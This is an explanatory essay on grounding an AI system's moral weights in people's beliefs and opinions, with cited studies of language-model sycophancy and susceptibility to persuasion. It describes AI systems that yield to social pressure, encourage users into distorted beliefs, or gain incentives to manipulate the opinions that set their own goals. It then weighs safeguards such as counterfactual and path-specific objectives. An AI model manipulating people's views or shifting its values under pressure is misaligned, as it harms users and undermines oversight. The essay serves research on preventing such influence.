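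A report can still be informative when the person making it has a stake in the outcome. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an informed sender who advises someone whose decision affects them both. They proved that the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that she can reveal more when the two want similar things.

Suppose an expert knows what credence in A the evidence supports. The AI knows only that this figure is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sets A's weight to its best estimate. The expert wants the weight to be 0.1 higher than the evidence supports. If the AI believed the exact figure she reported, she would add 0.1, and if it subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, she would add more. But she can credibly say whether the true figure is above or below 0.3. The AI then sets the weight to the middle of the range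 she reports, which is 0.65 or 0.15. If the true figure is exactly 0.3, she wants a weight of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. She prefers 0.15 if the true figure is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 if it is higher, so she has no reason to lie.

She could credibly distinguish three ranges if she wanted the weight to be only 0.05 too high, but the AI could learn nothing from her if she wanted it to be 0.25 or more too high. The loss of detail hurts her too. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns the facts, both sides prefer the arrangement with the most ranges.

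Honest members of a distrusted group still have one good option, which is to give arguments for their view. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides earlier research by whether it studies claims that people can make without penalty even if they are false, or information that the listener can verify. "I believe A" is a claim of the first kind, whereas an argument for A is closer to verifiable information, because the AI can check its steps without trusting the person who offers it. Considering arguments makes belief-grounded weights less dependent on sincerity, though it favours groups that are good at arguing, and a dishonest group can still leave out the arguments against its view.

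### Can an AI tell where opinions came from?

An AI can protect its weights by modelling what causes people's opinions, because the same 7–3 split can justify a credence of 0.84, 0.70 or 0.50 depending on how it arose. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four kinds of independence and show that which one applies depends on the causal network through which people form their views. The AI would have to know a good deal about that network and reason well about it.

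*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the reasoning. It tested 13 open-weight language models on conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, each with a named source. Most of the models trusted governments and newspapers more than individuals. But when the same social media user's claim appeared twice, every model preferred it to a government source that contradicted it. The models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of witnesses. Repeating the claim shifted their preferences by about 30 percentage points on average, nearly as much as adding a second user who agreed (34 points), while putting both users' names above a single copy of the claim shifted them by only 6 points.

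Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility worked better, cutting the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79%. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, and all were much weaker than the best current systems. More capable AI may be able to avoid this tendency, but developers need to test for it.

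Conservation of expected evidence offers another test, since it implies that an AI's starting view alone should not predict which way it will change its mind. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested this in six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The effect was almost three times as strong on value-laden questions from a debating forum as on forecasting questions, and telling models to think critically did not reliably reduce it. An AI with this habit could grow more confident in a moral theory without new evidence and without persuading anyone.

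Newer models may err in the opposite direction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models over-reacted to new data when they searched for promising candidates in laboratory problems. If they also over-reacted to moral testimony, a sudden wave of opinion would move their moral weights too far. The two papers tested very different tasks, so it is unclear which error an AI would make with its moral weights.

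AI systems may also misjudge whom to distrust. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four models to rate their agreement with various statements. Three of the four agreed significantly less when told they had written the statements themselves than when they saw no source. A label alone can evidently change a model's verdict, which is worrying if the label names a religion or a political party. Consulting several models would help only partly, since Hossain and colleagues found even stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

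Researchers could adapt the design of *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) to moral testimony. The study gives models conflicting estimates from several people in a group conversation. It varies how one person supports her estimate, from a bare claim to a plausible method with impossible statistics, and how many others agree with her. It then measures how far the model's answer lies from the others' average in the direction of her estimate. A moral version could also vary whether the people who agree had reached their views separately, copied one another or recently spoken with the model.

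Even an AI that reasoned perfectly would lack some of the facts it needs to correct for its influence, because it can keep records of its own conversations but not of what people say to each other afterwards. Suppose one of the two converts persuades a third supporter of B, so that the split becomes 8–2. The AI counts its two converts as supporters of B again and arrives at 6–4. It has corrected for all the influence it knows about, but its credence in A is still 0.69.

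## What weaknesses do belief-based weights have of their own?

Even an AI that could trace every opinion to its source would need people to give it starting credences and a way of recognising moral evidence. Some of the resulting weaknesses would remain even if those people were honest and the AI reasoned perfectly. The starting credences would still be a choice, nobody could check them against a known answer, and there may be no moral truths for them to be about. Other weaknesses, such as biased expert panels and models that yield to pressure, come from how developers would set the weights in practice.

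### Who chooses the starting credences?

Bayes' rule determines how an AI should revise a credence but not where it should start. For the ten people who split 7–3 in favour of theory A, the table shows the weight A gets under different starting credences and assumptions about how often people judge such questions correctly.

| Starting credence in A | People are right 50% of the time | 55% | 60% |
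|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The same ten answers can justify almost any weight, depending on the starting credence. In science, a poor starting credence usually matters less as evidence accumulates. Moral opinions do less to correct it when people rely on the same writings. If those writings point to the true theory 70% of the time, agreement among any number of readers can't raise a starting credence of 0.1 above 0.21. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, who favour acting on credences, say it is difficult to work out what one's credences in moral views are or ought to be.

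Designers also decide what counts as evidence. Alice and Bob would agree on what evidence would show whether the cinema is open, but Robinson points out that people who disagree about morality often disagree about what counts as good evidence. Designers who accept religious experience as evidence will reach different credences from those who accept only arguments.

Some of these choices look purely technical. Szabo and Modgil let designers reduce a theory's credence separately for each act, according to how reliably the theory judges that act. In their hospital example, utilitarianism keeps its full credence when the robot considers saving the patient, but its credence is multiplied by 0.1 when the robot considers saving the insulin. Such adjustments can make the robot choose one act even though every theory prefers another. Suppose utilitarianism and a duty-based theory start with credences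 of 0.5 each. Utilitarianism scores the insulin at 10 and the patient at 9, while the duty-based theory scores them at 2 and 1. After the adjustment, utilitarianism's credence for the insulin is only 0.09, so the insulin totals 2.7 and the patient totals 5. Szabo and Modgil defend this kind of result as a sensible response to unreliable predictions, but few members of the public would notice that the factor of 0.1 had determined the robot's choice.

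The argument from domination applies to belief-grounded weights too, because a company that picks the starting credences can build in its own doctrine. If it appoints experts to pick them, a small panel is much cheaper to sway than a population. Suppose 20 experts each report a credence in A, and the AI uses the average. Getting one expert to report 1 instead of 0.4 raises A's weight by 0.03. In the earlier survey of 1,000 people, the same rise took 53 false respondents. In a count of 50 million adults, it would take 1.5 million converts, who would cost $72–113 million at the price Simon cites. An expert may also exaggerate unprompted, and whoever appoints the panel can choose people who already favour A.

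Counting opinions doesn't avoid such choices either. Experts can also publish their reasons and declare their interests, and a median with phantom reports would remove each expert's incentive to exaggerate. Developers could try several starting credences and look more closely at any decision that changes with the one they use. These precautions would make it harder for a few people to capture the weights, but they would not give everyone an equal say.

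### No answer key

A weather service can reward forecasters for honesty because it eventually finds out whether it rained. It can use a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her real credence. The best-known rule sets a penalty equal to the squared gap between the report and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. If her credence is *p* and she reports *r*, she expects a penalty of

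*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when she reports *p*. With a credence of 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 if she is honest and 0.30 if she reports 1.

No observable outcome will ever show whether utilitarianism is true, so an expert who exaggerates her credence in it faces no penalty, and nobody can use her record to judge how far to trust her. Developers have the same problem with an AI. They can test whether the scientific claims to which it gives a credence of 0.7 turn out true about 70% of the time, but they can't run that test on moral theories.

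Economists have looked for ways to reward honesty when there is no known answer. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) credits Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser with introducing peer prediction in 2005, a method that compares people's answers with each other. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be true and each expert is right 60% of the time. An expert who believes A should think there is a 52% chance that a colleague also believes A (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If she believes B, she should put that chance at 48%. The designers turn her answer into the matching forecast and use the scoring rule to score it against the colleague's answer.

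If her colleague is honest, the expert expects a penalty of 0.2496 if she is honest too and 0.2512 if she lies. Even if the designers charged $1,000 per unit of penalty, lying would cost her only $1.60 more, which would hardly deter someone who wanted to move an AI's weights. If the experts all agree to say A whatever they believe, each one's penalty falls to 0.2304, so they do better by colluding than by being honest.

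Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Her answer then earns

log(share of people who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose 40% of people say A and 60% say B, but the average predictions were 30% for A and 68% for B. (These are geometric averages, so they can sum to less than 100%.) Everyone who said A scores about 0.29, and everyone who said B scores about −0.13. Someone who believes A will normally take her own opinion as a sign that A is more common than other people think, so she expects more people to say A than were predicted to. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

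With belief-based weights, designers don't need to know in advance what people believe, whereas with peer prediction they do. But according to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Prelec found that the gap between the rewards for honest and deceptive answers shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each opinion is, or when they give the same answer for different reasons. Both conditions seem normal in ethics. Published surveys of philosophers show what share hold each view, and two people can accept utilitarianism for quite different reasons.

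Prelec's method also assumes that people had the same beliefs before each received some private evidence. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that researchers could easily check this from people's answers, but that no study had reported doing so. It also notes that dishonest arrangements can reward people at least as well as honest ones under this method too. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) proposes an alternative that restricts how people may revise their beliefs, but it still assumes that they start with the same ones, which is hard to accept for a lifelong utilitarian and a devout Catholic.

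Even a perfect reward for honesty would only get people to say what they think, which may be false. Developers can look for signs of bad reasoning, such as being able to predict from an AI's starting view which way it will change its mind. But an AI with absurd starting credences could pass every such test. Better survey design can't remove this weakness, because it comes from basing the weights on beliefs.

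### Arguing with the AI

A persuader can change an AI's credences by convincing only the AI, whereas changing a headcount requires convincing many people. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer risky requests. Each model then debated another model, or listened to one trying to persuade it, before answering again. The researchers also recorded what the models chose to do in tasks that called for taking a side. The persuasion figures below are for attempts based on information.

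| Model | Answers changed after debate | Answers changed after persuasion | Actions changed after debate | Actions changed after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 19.4% |

Random inconsistency probably doesn't explain GPT-5's result, because the model changed only 1.7% of its answers to political questions after doing its own research on political figures. But a changed answer can be an improvement, since an AI with belief-based weights should respond to good arguments. Geng and colleagues had no answer key, so they could not say which changes were improvements.

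More recent models seem better in some respects at resisting pressure to change their answers. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, which they answered on a seven-point scale. When GPT-4o was falsely told that it had previously given a different answer, it came to favour that answer 90% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 12% of the time. In another test, a model discussed each dilemma with three copies of itself. When all three disagreed with it, the more capable models abandoned their first answer in 41.5% of trials and the less capable ones in 91.5%. However, the less capable group contained only two models, and GPT-5.4 lost more confidence in its first answer than the older GPT-4o did.

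The models' resistance also had little to do with the quality of the arguments. They moved 30–50% of the way towards a view one or two points from their own, but only 7–24% of the way towards one at least four points away. Wang and Koch point out that a distant view isn't necessarily wrong. A persuader might therefore do best by leading an AI to an extreme position in small steps, while an honest critic who states a radical but correct view all at once gets little response.

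*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested pressure that contained no arguments, only a claim that experts or most people favoured an answer. Nine mostly older models abandoned moral answers that matched the benchmark in 37.1% of cases, and switched to the benchmark's answer in 36.8% of cases where they had started with a different one. On factual questions, they moved more readily towards the right answer than away from it. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell helpful moral pressure from harmful pressure. Their data don't quite establish this, because the models agreed with the moral benchmark only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, which is no better than chance. If the benchmark's labels had so little to do with the models' initial answers, we would expect equal rates in both directions anyway. The experiment does show that a mere claim of support,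 which is easy to make, often changes a model's moral answer.

Asking the models to reason step by step made them easier to sway. The rate at which they abandoned answers that matched the benchmark rose from 37.1% to 50.7%. Kim and Flanigan examined 250 moral cases in which a model had given way, and in about 82% of them the pressure had distorted the model's reasoning. In the others, the model usually reasoned to the benchmark's answer and then gave the opposite one. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found that persuasion changed 53 of 60 judgments when a model's reasoning had drifted between ethical frameworks, and 41 of 60 when it had kept to one. These counts include judgments that the model only modified.

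An AI could also persuade itself that a convenient moral theory is true. If its designers score it by its own latest credences, it gets a higher score when it puts more credence in whichever theory is easier to satisfy. An AI that follows Bayes' rule can't plan to shift its credences this way, but a language model that finds reasons for whatever it already leans towards might do so unintentionally.

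Making models harder to sway reduces helpful changes in their judgments as well as harmful ones. When Kim and Flanigan told models to judge independently of what others think, harmful changes fell from 37.1% to 16.3%, and helpful ones fell from 36.8% to 17.2%. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), which tested moral judgments about images, likewise found that some of the steadiest models almost never corrected their mistakes.

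A better defence is to stop ordinary conversations from changing the weights. The changes that Geng and colleagues measured came from text the model had just read, so a new conversation would start from the original model unless its memory or later training carried the change over. A developer could hold the credences fixed between reviews and have several people and models examine any argument for revising them. This would prevent most users from making lasting changes to the AI's credences through argument. It would also give the reviewers more power, and some bad arguments would still get past them, as they do with human experts.

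### Can outsiders check a credence?

Belief-based weights are harder to check than weights based on surveys. If a developer claims that 50% of people hold a theory when only 40% do, another pollster can survey 1,000 people and will probably get a result between 37% and 43%. No survey can expose the mistake when a developer claims a credence of 0.50 and the evidence supports only 0.40. An auditor could check that the final credences follow from the starting ones, but only if the developer publishes the starting credences, the evidence and the assumptions about how reliable that evidence is. The auditor would still need moral argument to judge whether the starting credences were reasonable.

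An auditor has even less evidence to check if the credences exist only inside a trained model. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, measured how certain 32 open models were about versions of the trolley problem, in which a person must decide whom a runaway tram will hit. Certainty varied more between models than between the problem's nine moral dimensions, which suggests that it depends mainly on a model's design and training. Randomly switching off parts of a model while it answered made it less certain and brought its choices closer to people's. So a technical setting with no moral content can change what looks like a moral credence. A model may also act on a different credence from the one it states. In debates run by Geng and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet changed about 25% of its answers but 40% of its actions.

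People may also be less willing to accept weights they can't check. Someone whose theory gets 2% of the weight after a fair count has lost a vote, but someone whose theory gets a credence of 0.02 learns that the AI considers her almost certainly wrong. Robinson replies that a rule treating everyone's judgment as equally good evidence might be just as acceptable, but this helps only if designers use such a rule. Courts are a more encouraging comparison, because judges don't count opinions, yet people often accept rulings they dislike when the judges publish their reasons. Developers can publish reasons too, which makes this a more practical problem than the lack of an independent measurement, which is a problem in principle.

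### If there are no moral truths

Belief-based weights seem to presuppose moral truths, since they use credences in moral theories. Robinson assumes that there are moral truths, but says that if there aren't, compromise solutions may be the only ones that make sense. If every moral claim is false, the credence in every theory should be 0, and the weights can't sum to 1. Non-cognitivists hold instead that a moral judgment expresses something like a desire, which can't be true or false.

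MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord explain why non-cognitivists struggle to make sense of moral uncertainty. A moral judgment involves two separate quantities, how certain a person is and how important she thinks the matter is. She may be nearly sure that bodily pleasure has moderate value but doubtful that autonomy has great value. If the judgment is a desire, it has only its strength, which can't represent both quantities. Expected choiceworthiness needs certainty for the weights and importance for the scores.

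Several philosophers have tried to supply the missing quantity:

- James Lenman treats certainty as a person's belief about what an improved version of herself would want, and importance as how strongly that improved self would want it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that she could be sure what her improved self would want and still wonder whether it was right.
- Michael Ridge adds the strength of her desire to do what an ideal adviser would approve of, relative to her other desires. The objection is that she would then become less certain about morality whenever she fell in love, because her other desires would grow stronger.
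- Andrew Sepielli measures certainty by how strongly she favours blaming people for an act, and importance by how much blame she favours. But depression could weaken the first attitude without making her any less sure that the act is wrong.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord conclude that non-cognitivists face considerable obstacles, but they don't claim to have shown that the task is impossible. Work on it continues. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor argues that people who say "I might be mistaken" about a moral belief are expressing moral uncertainty, and considers how to understand that uncertainty in terms of desire-like attitudes. The blog post *Noncognitivism, 'ought', and uncertainty* suggests first accepting that people have genuine moral credences, then explaining how to interpret them in a world without moral facts.

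These replies may show that moral credences make sense without moral truths. But they don't clearly preserve the protection against persuasion, which depended on a truth the AI can't alter.

Robinson rejects the argument that designers should assume moral truths exist because nothing is lost if there are none. She answers that a decision could still be rational or irrational in a world without moral facts. She also rejects the opposite argument, that designers should choose a compromise because it doesn't rely on the disputed claim that moral facts exist. People also disagree about how to handle disagreement, so no method avoids every disputed claim.

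Her own test, moral risk, combines the chance of a moral mistake with how bad the mistake would be, so a method that is right more often can still be riskier. Suppose an expert panel gets 10% of decisions wrong and a public vote gets 30% wrong, but the panel's average mistake does 100 units of harm and the public's does 20. The expected harm per decision is then 10 units for the panel and 6 for the public vote.

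Which method is riskier depends on the details of each. Robinson thinks that treating philosophers' views as evidence about a right to free healthcare may be much less risky than inferring people's healthcare preferences from their Amazon purchases and seeking a compromise. But she thinks better information about preferences could make the compromise less risky. She also warns that a method based on evidence may make everything depend on how the AI gathers and uses that evidence. So designers who are confident that there are moral truths, but have little idea how to recognise evidence for them, could still have good reason to count opinions.

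## Which changes of opinion should the weights follow, and how can the rest be kept out?

Designers who base moral weights on people's opinions want the weights to change when people learn something, but not when someone has misled them. An AI can teach people or mislead them. Suppose a chatbot accurately tells Hugo how farmers keep breeding sows, and he comes to care more about animals. It gives Ines an invented statistic, and she comes to care more too. Both then report their new views honestly. If the designers exclude every change that an AI helped to cause, they exclude what Hugo learned along with Ines's mistake.

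Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that rewarding an AI for leaving users' views unchanged might lead it to stop them from changing their minds even when they want to. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* therefore argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor hold back legitimate changes. But researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

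### Approval and accuracy as tests

One test is whether a person would have approved of the change beforehand. This would protect Bob, the sceptic in Carroll and colleagues' example, who did not want an AI to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. But people can't judge an argument they haven't heard, and many people in the 1960s would have refused in advance to give up their prejudices. Similarly, a person can learn what parenthood is like for her only by becoming a parent (*effective altruism and transformative experience*, 2021). Designers could ask people to approve a method instead of a conclusion. For example, Ines might agree to hear the best arguments on both sides about farm animals without agreeing to be convinced. This would let people learn, but they rarely give such consent before a moral question comes up in an ordinary conversation, such as one about dinner.

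Alternatively, designers could ask people afterwards whether they approve of the change. Kanwal and Tran propose to limit an AI's influence partly by how dissatisfied a person would be with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she ends up with, which they call reflective endorsement. But a change can itself cause people to approve of it. Many parents come to prefer having had the particular child they had, and Bob would be glad of his conversion once it had happened. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that for life-changing choices, the standard of making people better off by their own judgment gives no unique answer, because they might be happy either way.

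Some evidence suggests that people approve of influence that harms them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs, hand over their moral judgments or act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. In about 50 cases, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs with the AI's encouragement, and most still held them. By contrast, people who had sent messages the AI wrote for them often regretted it immediately. Asking people afterwards may therefore reveal bad actions more reliably than bad beliefs. The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted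 moral judgment, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation.

Under a test of accuracy, designers would count a change of opinion only if the AI had told the person nothing false. This test doesn't depend on anyone's approval. It would count Hugo's change of mind but not Ines's, and the experiment by Costello and colleagues on conspiracy theories suggests that it would also filter out some manipulation. But an AI can mislead people with true facts if it describes only the worst farms, or only the best, and a purely moral argument may contain no facts to check.

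### Comparing AI influence with deliberation

Designers could instead compare the change with how opinions change when people discuss a question under good conditions. In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree. The organisers then survey the citizens again.

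*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four American deliberative polls as a standard for judging AI influence. The polls covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, climate policy and the behaviour of chatbots. The researchers assigned three quarters of 4,088 Americans to discuss one of these topics with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest to talk with a model about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. After conversations averaging ten minutes, people's views had moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots.

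Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. The link was statistically significant for both groups of proposals, but there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate and less enjoyable than most of the others.

The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but hardly changed in the AI conversations (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given people answers they wanted to hear, which a stranger from the other party is less likely to do. They did not test this explanation.

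An AI may shift average opinion much as deliberation does without giving people good reasons. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. Comparing the shifts can also hide opposite effects on some proposals. Suppose deliberation moves opinion on three proposals by +1, +0.5 and −0.5, and an AI moves it by +1, +0.4 and +0.3. The correlation between the two sets of shifts is about 0.84, although the AI moved opinion on the last proposal in the opposite direction from deliberation.

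Averages miss much of the change that deliberation causes. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large deliberative polls, found that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together. If a tenth of the population moves from theory A to theory B for good reasons and another tenth moves the other way because of a misleading advert, neither theory's share changes, so comparing averages would not reveal the advert's effect.

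The deliberative polls are an imperfect standard too. Experts choose the briefing material, people in another random sample might have changed their minds differently, and the results go out of date. The 65 proposals concerned policies in one country, not moral theories. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to match the polls. An AI trained that way could learn to push people towards the recorded results by whatever means worked, so a match with the polls would no longer be evidence that its influence was benign.

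### Eight ways to score an AI

Even with a test of legitimate change, designers would still have to decide how to score an AI that can influence people. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either rewards unwanted influence or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. They assumed that designers already know how people judge outcomes and how the AI would change those judgments, so better measurement would not solve the problem. The table restates their results in terms of moral views.

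| Views by which the designers score the AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those people hold at each moment | Rewards converting people to views that are easier to satisfy |
| Those people hold at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so any influence that ends in approval pays |
| Those people held at the start | Can lock in old views, or serve an ambition people have come to hate |
| Those people hold now, with no planning ahead | Still rewards tricks that work at once, such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
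| Those people would have held without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on those views, and can still reward influence |
| Those people hold at each moment, provided they are what people would have held without the AI | Often leaves inaction as the best policy |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers must choose it, and serving it can still lead people away from it |
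| All those people could come to hold, none of which may rate the AI's conduct below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective is the researchers' own proposal for allowing influence that is clearly good. Suppose policy X is worth 10 by theory A and 0 by theory B, policy Y is worth 0 by A and 10 by B, and doing nothing is worth 2 by both. If the AI could persuade the whole population of either theory, the objective would rule out both policies, because each would be worth 0 to a population that held the opposing theory, less than doing nothing. If opinion could move only between 30% and 70% for A, both policies would be worth at least 3, so both would be allowed. The objective therefore lets a more persuasive AI do less. When it allows both policies, it doesn't determine which to choose.

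Carroll and colleagues prove with simple invented cases that each objective can fail, but not that it fails often. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people without a theory of whose wishes count still manage to help friends whose wishes change.

### Freezing the count or estimating what it would have been

The simplest safeguard is for the designers to take a census of people's moral views only once, before they release the AI. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with an envelope. If designers tell an AI to pursue the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change that goal, but if they tell it to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the goal itself.

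A frozen census is cheap and hard for the AI to influence, but it sets the weights permanently from a single count, so a campaign that inflates its numbers needs to succeed only once. It also preserves the prejudices of its time. *ProgressGym* (2024) describes moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, as the force that has historically counteracted the entrenchment of bad values. A frozen census would keep such progress out of the weights.

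The counterfactual method that Armstrong and colleagues propose allows some change. The designers tell the AI to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on. It can still write a message, but its own message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. More generally, the designers pick a default policy, which is a fixed way for the AI to behave, and define the goal by what would have happened under it:

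P(goal | world) = Σ P(history | default policy, world) × P(goal | history)

The sum runs over all possible histories. A process defined in this way is uninfluenceable.

In the grid with the two parents, the default policy was to ask the mother. In a test where all four combinations of answers were equally likely, an ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer, and earned 2.45 on average when scored by the mother's answer. The counterfactual agent walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0. In the test where the ordinary agent avoided both parents and took the money, the counterfactual agent correctly fetched the stethoscope. But the mother's answer was the right one only because the designers had chosen that default, and a different default could have made the father's answer right.

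For moral weights, the default might be an AI that was never released, or one that declines to discuss morality. In the drift example, an AI that always argues for the leading theory raises A's share from 55% to 73% in ten years. The counterfactual weight would stay at 0.55 if nothing else changed people's minds, and would otherwise follow the changes they would have made without the AI. It would also exclude what Hugo learned from the chatbot, unless he would have learned it elsewhere.

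Nobody can survey a population that has had no contact with the AI, so designers must estimate its views. That estimate gets less reliable every year. Simulated people are still a poor substitute for that population. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used AI agents built from real respondents' survey records to re-run a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents matched neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes. Agents that debated were not consistently closer to the real panel than agents that reasoned alone.

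### Giving no credit for changed opinions

Even an AI with fixed weights may want to change people's moral views, because those views affect what people do. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to remove this motive. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want from it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it, and gives political beliefs as one example. The designers score each act as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action, so the AI gets no reward for results it achieves by changing that part.

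In their illustration, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person in and takes the short path. The modified robot calculates its score as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the modified robot takes the short path, so it responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but has no reason to cause them.

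Suppose an AI that gives weight to animal welfare can either design better barns, which would reduce suffering by 4 units, or run a campaign, which would reduce it by 9. Eight of those 9 units would come from people who changed their moral views and stopped eating meat. Under ordinary scoring, the campaign scores higher, by 9 to 4. If the AI gets no credit for benefits that come from changing people's opinions, the barns score higher, by 4 to 1. That rule would also give the AI no credit for good moral teaching or for correcting a cruel misconception.

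The method slows drift but does not stop it. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulated recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. Users' tastes changed more slowly, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. But tastes drifted even when the system recommended articles at random. The method is therefore safe only if opinions are fairly robust to unintended influence, which is difficult to prove. Designers also need a causal model of how the AI's actions affect beliefs, and beyond a single step no experiment can measure these effects without further assumptions. They must also decide which parts of the world count as delicate, which is itself an ethical choice.

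### Slower updates, independent counts and unexposed groups

Designers who keep a live count can at least make the weights change more slowly. If each weight is the average of the last five annual surveys, a burst of persuasion that raises one survey's result by 11 points raises the weight by only 2.2. This works best against effects that fade within a year. Averaging surveys taken a few days apart would not help, because the shifts in moral judgments that Teng and colleagues produced lasted at least two weeks.

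A cap on how fast weights can change limits the effect of steady pressure but doesn't remove it. If A's weight can rise by at most one percentage point a year, the AI that always argues for the leading theory brings it to 0.75 after 20 years, instead of 0.84 without the cap. The delay gives people time to notice and object. But the cap also delays good changes. A theory whose support quickly rose from 20% to 60% would need 40 years to get its full weight.

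An independent body could run the survey, as electoral commissions run elections. It would decide when to hold the survey, whom to ask and how to word the questions, so the AI could not delay a survey likely to produce unwelcome results or remind only one side to answer. This would not protect people's opinions from manipulation before the survey. The safeguard would also be weaker if the body used the same AI to draft questions or classify written answers. Whoever appointed the body's staff would also gain some power over the weights.

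To estimate what people would have believed without the AI, researchers could randomly assign some people to go without it and compare their views with those of users. The assignment has to be random because people who avoid AI by choice probably differ from everyone else in their moral views. With about 2,100 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about three percentage points.

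People in a comparison group that doesn't use the AI would still talk to people who do. If the AI raises A's share among users from 55% to 65%, and conversation passes on half of that change, A's share in the comparison group rises to 60%. The designers would then correct for only half of the AI's influence. It is also a lot to ask people to go without a useful assistant for years, and the group, like any small sample, would be a tempting target for bribes.

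A comparison group that only avoided the AI would keep out what Hugo learned along with Ines's mistake. To let good arguments back in, designers could have some of the group's members serve on a panel that hears the AI's strongest arguments alongside replies from people and other models, with fact-checkers present. The weights would follow a change of opinion only if it survived this deliberation. The panel would probably reject Ines's invented statistic and accept the facts that persuaded Hugo. This seems the most promising way to separate learning from error, though it is expensive, and the people who choose the replies and the fact-checkers could tilt the result.

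### A society that improves and one that gets worse

Suppose support for theory A, which gives animals' suffering its proper importance, rises from 20% to 60% over 30 years in one society and falls from 60% to 20% in another. In both, 30 of the 40 percentage points of change would have happened without the AI. The table shows A's weight at the end.

| How the designers set the weight | Society that improves | Society that gets worse |
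|---|---|---|
| Live count | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Frozen census | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual method | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Live count, capped at half a point a year | 0.35 | 0.45 |

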